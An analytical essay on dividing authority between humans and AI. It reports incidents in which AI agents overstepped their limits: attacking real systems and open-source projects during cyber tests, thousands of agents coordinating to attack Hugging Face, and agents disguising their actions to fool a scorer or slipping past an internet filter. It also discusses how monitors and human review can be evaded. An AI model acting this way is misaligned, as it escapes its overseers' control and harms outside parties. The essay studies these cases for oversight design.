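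Ambiguity therefore explains less here than it did in the shutdown tests. A clearly drafted remit would probably help a council that supervises a monitoring AI, but the AI might still treat an action as permitted because no clause mentions it. A veto also depends on someone noticing the action. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's runs began on July 25, and its security team discovered them on July 28. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

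### Why the rates disagree

At least four tests have examined whether GPT-5.6 Sol stays within its limits, with results ranging from 3 to 48 percent. One comes from an AISI study of cheating on cybersecurity evaluations, described in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Another is OpenAI's own, which Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts with outside testers' findings.

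| Test | What counted as overstepping | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cheating study, July 2026 | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% | Every model did so at least sometimes |
| AISI's 122 runs, July 2026 | Taking an unsanctioned action on the live internet | 3% (1 of 35 runs) | Mythos 5: 21% (9 of 43); five others: none in 44 |
| OpenAI's own test | Going beyond the authorized target | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
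| AISI simulation, September 2026 | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.5: none, in a smaller set |

The last two rows put Sol and Astra in opposite order. OpenAI also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take unauthorized or destructive actions in realistic workplace tests. One possible reason is that AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, and Astra is far more skilled. On a hardened practice network described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra succeeded in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. Sol's rate may therefore be low partly because it couldn't complete attacks it was willing to make. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because Astra often asked for permission before any attack and Sol never did.

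Even so, the people targeted care about whether attacks succeed. If Astra were no more willing than Sol to exceed its remit but much better at it, a council that replaced Sol with Astra would still face more successful violations.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorization. It sometimes continued a task without asking the user, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The press accounts give no rates for these failures, so the model can't be compared with those in the table.

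The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said that it remains hard to build an agent that persists through obstacles but stays within its authority, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Similarly, an upgraded monitoring AI that catches more forbidden training runs could also be worse at accepting that it isn't allowed to cut the power. The old version's record would then be poor evidence of how the new one would behave.

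### Models that stopped or asked first

Some models did hold back. In September, Anthropic analyzed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One internal research model at first concluded that it was in a replica of the internet. When it realized its target was real, it stopped the attack at once. But it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same run, so the original stop may have been luck.

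Claude Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether the attack was authorized. It knew it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed this, because the company had the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. That is somewhat better than AISI's result for the same model, though the two teams tested different incidents.

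Models also behave very differently in the same situation. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also replayed the AISI incident from one point in the record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. So not every capable model overreaches frequently under pressure, but even a 30 percent rate would be far too high for a system that could shut down a country's computing clusters.

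Replays start from the point where a model is most likely to overreach, and overreach is much rarer across all runs. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. That search missed the incident involving Opus 4.6, but a later search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. An agent that can finish its task as intended has little reason to overreach, so this low rate is weak evidence of how the same models behave when they are stuck.

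A human veto depends most on the AI asking for permission, and the September simulation shows how this can fail. Astra often asked before attacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra received an automated reply saying to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The automated reply was odd, since a supervisor who says "use your judgment" has arguably delegated the decision. But a busy council could easily do something similar by acknowledging requests automatically or letting staff send a standard answer. In the cluster example, the AI's request for a new power has no effect until the council approves it. That rule protects the council only if the AI treats anything short of a clear yes as a no, and a council that doesn't use its veto would rarely give a clear yes or no.

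### Finishing a task or seeking authority

An agent can exceed its remit to help with its current task. It can also try to gain or keep powers the task doesn't need, or to make humans less able to overrule it later. Only the second kind of behavior is an attempt to gain lasting authority. To distinguish the two, evaluators can check whether the agent keeps a power that is no longer useful for the task and whether it acts against the people who oversee it.

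The best evidence on whether AI systems stay within their remit comes from the largest incident so far. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

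They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents could produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find clues about how to fool the scorer. No check of their records existed, so they could have simply submitted the answers.

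Much of what the agents did fits a motive limited to their tasks. One agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to break into. It seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had reason to keep its access to a major company's servers. About 7 percent of the records contained actions that agents had disguised. In every case investigators saw where agents reasoned about changing their records, the agents wanted to trick the scorer and didn't mention deceiving humans.

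Other details are harder to reconcile with that motive. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. The investigators found that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The agents used conventions such as STOP and VETO to manage shared tools among themselves, but these gave humans no say. The agents also gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out, but over 90 percent of the agents active on the board at its height took part.

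The smaller incidents point more clearly to models overreaching to complete a task. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. AISI similarly attributes the July actions to agents trying to solve the challenge, and reports that none of them attacked AISI's own systems. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so its means of overreaching remained available after its run ended, though it probably wasn't trying to build up power.

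These conclusions about motive all rely heavily on what the models wrote while they worked, which can be misleading. In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation after finding that Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, did catch such behavior. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

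With that caution, the incidents show AI systems exceeding their limits to complete tasks, but they don't show systems trying to secure lasting authority over humans. That is reassuring about motives, but less so about mixed authority, because a monitoring AI's task has no end. A hacking exercise is over once the agent submits an answer, whereas extra power will be as useful next year as it is today to a monitor that has to prevent forbidden training runs. The monitor could therefore keep powers it was never given, even if it didn't want power for its own sake, and its remit would grow in practice while the written one stayed the same.

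The council could still tell the two motives apart by changing the task. If it stopped the monitoring of medical clusters, a monitor that cared only about its assigned job would no longer need access to them. The council could also avoid setting impossible tasks. If it ordered the monitor to let no violation through, but the monitor could catch only 80 percent of them within its remit, the monitor would be in much the same position as the agents on ExploitGym. Accepting an honest report that 20 percent got past would be safer.

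### Months of standing power

None of these tests or incidents involved an AI that held recognized institutional power for months. Anthropic's seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and the ExploitGym agents ran for several days at most. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the hardened practice network took 42.6 hours, about a hundredth of a six-month term as a monitor.

A monitor would also be in a different position from these agents. The agents had no official powers, so they had to break into systems to exceed their limits, whereas a monitor could exceed its limits by interpreting "suspend" too broadly. The agents also did not answer to a council that might refuse thirty requests and approve the thirty-first. A remit's gradual growth would be visible only over a long series of such decisions. Most of the evidence also comes from hacking exercises with the usual filters turned off, and Anthropic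 thinks the same behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. However, Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

A longer trial would be hard to make informative. If the powers were fake, the AI might notice and behave differently, which AISI names as the main limitation of its September results. If they were real and large, the trial would carry the risk it was meant to measure. Researchers could start with small but real powers, such as suspending jobs on one company's computers. Over several months, they could refuse some of the AI's reasonable requests, leave others unanswered and take back a power it had used well, then see whether it stayed within its remaining powers.

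## Experiments on people who can overrule a machine

If a monitoring AI asks before cutting power to a cluster, the outcome depends on how well the council judges the request. Researchers have studied people in a similar position, usually by showing them a machine's recommendation and letting them make the final decision. These people generally had to answer in every case. In the cluster example, however, a suspension stands if the council does nothing, so an inattentive council could do even less than an inattentive participant.

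One well-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It can lead the council to let a wrong suspension stand because the AI ordered it, or to overlook a suspicious run because the AI didn't report it. The experiments have also found that people can rely on a machine too little.

### Better recommendations, less effort

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each of them to judge 44 job applicants on mathematical ability alone. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so he could check every judgment. Some recruiters worked without help. The others saw recommendations from an algorithm that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time or almost always, and they knew which accuracy to expect. These are the results after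 the practice rounds, adjusted for differences between the recruiters:

| Algorithm's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each application when their algorithm was 75 percent accurate than when it was 85 percent accurate. The paper's more famous claim, that they also made better decisions with the worse algorithm, has weaker support. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05).

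Retellings have overstated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book by Ethan Mollick that describes recruiters with high-quality AI as lazy and says they made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In the experiment, they did slightly better than recruiters with no AI, though that difference could also be chance, and they spent almost as long on each application. A fairer reading seems to be that the weak algorithm made people look harder, rather than that the good one made them lazy.

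Recruiters also lost accuracy by overruling the algorithm. Those with the 85 percent algorithm could have scored 85 percent by always agreeing with it, but they scored about 74 percent. Those with the nearly perfect algorithm still rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations. Experienced recruiters gained less from the nearly perfect algorithm than inexperienced ones did, because they were more inclined to trust their own judgment.

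Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a simple model. Suppose that checking an application takes effort worth a tenth of a correct decision and always reveals the right answer. A recruiter who is 80 percent sure after seeing the recommendation will check and decide correctly, while one who is 92 percent sure won't check and will be wrong 8 percent of the time. A better algorithm can therefore lead to worse decisions until it is nearly perfect. This reasoning resembles Aghion and Tirole's account of why a superior stops studying a capable subordinate's proposals. But a council might not find the right answer even with great effort, and then a less accurate monitor would only add mistakes.

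### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists in a larger experiment, by contrast, gave the machine too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays. For some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, for others the patient's clinical history, and for others both. Five experienced specialists provided the standard for a correct diagnosis.

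The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, they moved their own closer to them, yet their average accuracy didn't improve. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent, but they combined this information badly with the AI's estimates.

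Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The first is automation neglect, giving the AI's information too little weight compared with one's own. The second is treating the AI's estimate as an independent opinion when it is based on the same X-ray the radiologist read. Suppose a radiologist initially thinks a disease is 50 percent likely, and a shadow on the image raises her estimate to 70 percent. The AI also estimates 70 percent from the same shadow. If she treats this as independent confirmation, she will raise her estimate to about 84 percent, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient.

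A council would be making the second mistake if it read a file compiled by the monitoring AI, found it convincing, and then took comfort from the AI's agreement. To correct the mistake, the council would need evidence from another source, such as its own inspectors, because reading the same file more carefully wouldn't help.

Agarwal and colleagues find that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's estimate properly with their own information, it is best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. This favors arrangements in which humans and an AI decide different matters over those in which humans approve everything the AI does. It also raises the problem of who sorts the cases. In the researchers' proposal, the AI's own estimate determines whether a human sees the case.

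### When a human improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision.

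The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a human made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both effects with the same type of participants and the same accuracy of AI:

| Task | Humans alone | AI alone | Human decides with AI's advice |
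|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it can't. If so, a council would get worse at judging when to use its veto just as the monitor became better than the council at the task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, so a monitor that provided these wouldn't necessarily help.

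A veto over a better AI could still be worth having despite these results, because an accuracy score counts a disastrous mistake the same as a trivial one. Suppose a council's interventions turn 20 correct decisions a year into wrong ones, each doing 1 unit of harm, but also prevent one mistake that would have done 100. The council has made the system less accurate but reduced the total harm by 80 units. This works only if the council can recognize the disastrous mistake, and few of these experiments were designed to test that.

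The experiments also used older systems. Dell'Acqua's algorithms predicted test scores, Agarwal and colleagues used an image classifier from 2019, and the pooled studies end in mid-2023. Those systems mostly offered a fixed recommendation, sometimes with an explanation. A current model can answer objections, which might help the council find a mistake or persuade it to drop a correct veto. The effects could therefore be much larger or smaller for a council that supervises such a model. The finding about relative skill is the most worrying to extrapolate, because plans for mixed authority involve models that would be better than their overseers at most of the job.

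### Oversight as a reason to adopt the machine

Weak oversight may be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that people generally can't do the checking the policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security, help legitimize faulty algorithms, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by pointing to the human in charge.

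In the cluster example, a government that would never let an AI suspend training runs by itself might allow it to if a council can cancel the suspensions. But if the council misses almost all the suspensions it should cancel, the veto has given the AI more authority with almost no restraint.

A defender of oversight could reply that these failures come from particular designs. Humans improved the results when they were better than the machine, as with the birds, and they had useful information that the machine lacked, as with the clinical histories. Beyond correcting individual decisions, someone with the authority to shut down the whole system can act when it fails obviously, even if she couldn't have spotted the earlier, subtler mistakes. For example, AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of discovering what their agents had done.

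This answers the claim that human oversight can't work, but it leaves much of Green's argument unanswered. Being able to shut a system down in an emergency doesn't justify telling the public that humans check each decision. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. That seems a reasonable demand to make of a council, and measuring how many bad decisions the council catches could meet it.

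### Who chooses the cases

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are bad, and a human reviewer can cancel any of them. If she works for eight hours and looks at everything, she has about 29 seconds for each decision. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment took an average of 2.79 minutes per patient, a pace at which 1,000 cases would take more than 46 hours. If she reviews only 50 decisions, she has almost ten minutes for each. The catch rates below are invented but allow for this difference in time:

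| What she reviews | Bad decisions among them | Share she catches | Bad decisions stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 50 chosen at random | 0.5 on average | 90% | 0.45 on average |
| 50 chosen well | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |

In this example, careful review of a well-chosen sample stops far more bad decisions than a hurried look at everything, which in turn stops more than careful review of a random sample. The choice of cases therefore matters more here than the reviewer's stamina, though Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call it crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue.

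Whoever selects the cases therefore holds much of the real authority. If the AI selects them and includes only one of the 10 bad decisions, the same reviewer stops 0.9 a day instead of 7.2. She may not notice, because she still catches 90 percent of the bad decisions she sees. This could happen without the AI intending it, because the AI would probably leave out the bad decisions it mistakenly believed were good.

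She can test the selection by also reviewing 10 decisions a day at random from the 950 that nobody sent her. Over 100 days, she will review 1,000 of them. If only 2 bad decisions a day escape the selection, she should find about 2 in total. If all 10 escape, she should find about 10. These random reviews stop very few bad decisions, but they help her estimate how many the selection misses. A second AI or a simple rule, such as reviewing every suspension that affects a hospital, could also pick some of the cases, so that the monitor alone doesn't control what humans see.

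Choosing cases well also reduces the harm the reviewer does. Suppose she wrongly cancels 5 percent of the good decisions she looks at. If she reviews everything, she cancels about 50 good decisions a day and stops 2 bad ones. With the well-chosen 50, she cancels about 2 good ones and stops 7.2 bad ones. A council that reviewed everything in a hurry might conclude that its veto did more harm than good and stop using it, when the real problem was how it chose its cases.

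### Planted errors

A reviewer who cancels nothing for a month may have had no bad decisions to cancel, or may have stopped checking. Her record can't show which, because nobody knows how many of the decisions were bad. Planting errors solves this by adding cases where the right answer is known.

Airport security has used this method, called threat image projection, for years. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether she caught or missed the test image. Supervisors can work out each screener's catch rate even if no real bomb passes through the machine.

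To test the council, someone would add fictitious suspensions to the files, each containing a mistake, and withdraw them before they affected a real training run. A few are enough to tell an attentive reviewer from an inattentive one. With five planted errors, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors has a 92 percent chance of catching at least four, while one who catches 20 percent has less than a 1 percent chance.

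A reviewer may miss a planted error because she wasn't paying attention or because she couldn't understand it. Planting both easy and hard errors helps tell these causes apart. If she misses a suspension order that names the wrong country, she probably isn't reading the files. If she catches that but misses a flaw in the technical analysis, she is reading files that she can't judge, and the council needs better experts or better tools.

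Planted errors may also give people a reason to stay alert. The reviewer in the example, checking 50 random decisions a day, would see a real bad decision about once every two days. With five planted errors a day, about one file in ten would contain a mistake. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked harder when they expected more mistakes, and planting errors could produce some of that effort without using a worse AI. But he did not test this, and the planted files would take time away from real ones.

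The method works only if the planted errors resemble the AI's real ones. Screeners know roughly what a gun looks like, but an advanced AI might make, or hide, mistakes that no human has thought to plant. A reviewer might also learn to recognize the fakes by their style. And the monitor shouldn't write the planted errors or know which files contain them, since it could make the tests easy or behave differently on those files. With any of these flaws, a high score would show that the council was paying attention, but not that it could catch this AI's real errors.

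The test also does not measure courage, since a delegate who readily cancels a fictitious suspension may still hesitate to cancel a real one that her own government supports.

### Whether people could take the work back

To take decisions back from an AI, humans have to be able to make them. The most direct evidence that working with AI could weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The clinics then used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

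Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because it didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so the second group of patients may have differed from the first in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture. Two of the clinics had unusually high detection rates at the start, which might have fallen even without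 AI.

The results with the AI switched on give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Yet an earlier trial had found that the same tool raised detection by about a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have already lost some skill. But detection would also have fallen, with and without AI, if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

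A Japanese study found no such decline in detection without AI, and doctors who had been good at it to begin with improved. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years, using more than 4,700 matched procedures. The longer period makes this study more relevant to a lasting arrangement, but it covers a single center, and the team included developers of the AI system. The editorial plays down the Polish result by attributing it especially to less experienced doctors, although the Polish study didn't include any.

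*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk with little evidence so far, at least in medicine. Even if we take the Polish result at face value, the doctors still had about four-fifths of their original detection rate after three months. They could have taken the work back the next day, though some patients would have been worse off.

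How easily people could recover would depend on the cause. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Attention might return quickly once people knew that nobody else was checking, but lost knowledge would take training to restore. A council could find out which problem it had by having its engineers judge some training runs without seeing the AI's verdict, then again after a few weeks of working without the AI.

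If the arrangement lasted for decades, most of the council's staff would never have done the work without AI, which is a separate problem. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, and their teachers could still do the task without the machine, whereas a council's recruits might have no teachers who could.

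## Working systems that divide authority between people and machines

Programmers now share decisions with AI agents that change code and run commands, and the division of authority between them can shift quickly in ordinary use. Operators of reactors and aircraft have shared decisions with automatic protective systems for decades. These systems are far simpler than AI agents, and some have kept the same division of authority for a generation or more.

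### When people stop reading permission requests

Anthropic designed Claude Code, its programming agent, to ask users before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users would fail to veto a dangerous one. To test whether they would, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced the command in one request per session with a clearly dangerous one.

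The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time. Their rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each command, blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length. The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

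The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database was at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping. Its data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

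The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections may only be requests for revision, but they show that people who approve commands with little scrutiny can still exercise real authority over what the agent sets out to do. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can compare them with what they wanted. Similarly, a council might be better at deciding which kinds of training run the monitoring AI should suspend than at reviewing every suspension.

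Many users had already given up their veto over commands. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

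In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it unless they agreed to switch. In auto mode, a classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user must approve actions manually again. Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest permission rules. Among users who moved to auto mode, the agent therefore gained freedom if they had been reading every request, but lost some if their rules had let it run nearly anything.

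Another AI thus took over a veto that people had mostly stopped using. If the experiment is a fair guide, this made users safer. A council with a similar record would have the same reason to let a second AI review the first one's suspensions, and it might be right to do so. But the humans would then rely on the second AI's aims as well as its skill. Anthropic's classifier still missed 7 percent of the deliberately difficult attacks that the safety company Apollo Research helped to devise, and Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

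### How trust changes with experience

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, compared new users of Claude Code with experienced ones. The Decoder (2026) reports that new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent, according to a summary on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users.

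They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation has the same form and the same weakness, because the user can recover only what the agent hasn't already made too hard to undo. It also requires her to be watching, and few people watch a screen for as long as the longest turns last. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

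Growing trust may explain only part of this shift. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users were just adjusting the product to their preferences. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could be because staff paid less attention or because a better model made fewer mistakes.

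The study concluded that people were still giving the models less latitude than the models could handle. This fits the claim in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that capability alone doesn't determine it. The default setting is a large part of that choice. Trust had moved people toward automatic approval over hundreds of sessions, whereas the August change of default affected every new session for anyone who hadn't chosen otherwise.

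### AI-led research at Anthropic

The shift has been faster inside Anthropic. The company's R&D Automation Index rates its AI research and development on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work, doing large pieces under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

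Anthropic built the index itself from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier self-measurement, a survey of model use, provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Work records avoid some problems of a survey, but the exact percentage still deserves little weight. The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough, however, that the direction is probably right.

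After looking more closely inside Anthropic, METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders can't fully check it, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly describes a model that is strong at carrying out specified experiments and weaker at choosing goals.

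Humans at Anthropic still choose what to work on, while Claude increasingly settles how, so the 26 percent doesn't mean that Claude makes a quarter of the company's research decisions. If Claude became good at choosing goals too, humans might still formally supervise it while making a smaller share of the decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how automation affects oversight as well as how extensive it is, which would help to distinguish these two situations.

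Safety monitoring at Anthropic suggests how small the human share of oversight can become. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of more than a billion. A second system reviewed transcripts afterward and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached humans.

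Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies that this process sends humans between one transcript in a million and one in two million. Employees also see the work of the agents they direct, so people check far more than that. But for the dangers this process is meant to catch, the software that ranks the transcripts has most of the real authority, because it chooses which ones humans review.

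#### When the reviewer is the slowest part

Human attention has become scarce elsewhere in the company too. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

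The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the constraint, and that Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a computing rule for how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. Suppose a feature takes 80 hours to write and 20 to review. If an AI writes it ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 28, of which review takes 20. Dropping the review would then save 20 hours, while making the AI even faster would save at most 8.

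Even if reviewers catch as many errors as before, then, the delay they cause seems harder and harder to justify. An agent that waits 80 percent of the time could do up to five times as much without the waits, though some of that waiting probably comes from sessions that people left open after they had what they needed. A company that keeps human review may also fall behind a rival that drops it. In the cluster example, the AI can suspend a run without waiting, so this pressure would fall mainly on the rule that the council must approve new powers. A government worried about a secret cluster might well ask why the AI has to wait three weeks for a council vote.

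### Ratchet or oscillation

Companies have also taken authority back from their agents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn and later restored internal access to a model built for long-running tasks. It also paused some of its training after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. In September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had slipped past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

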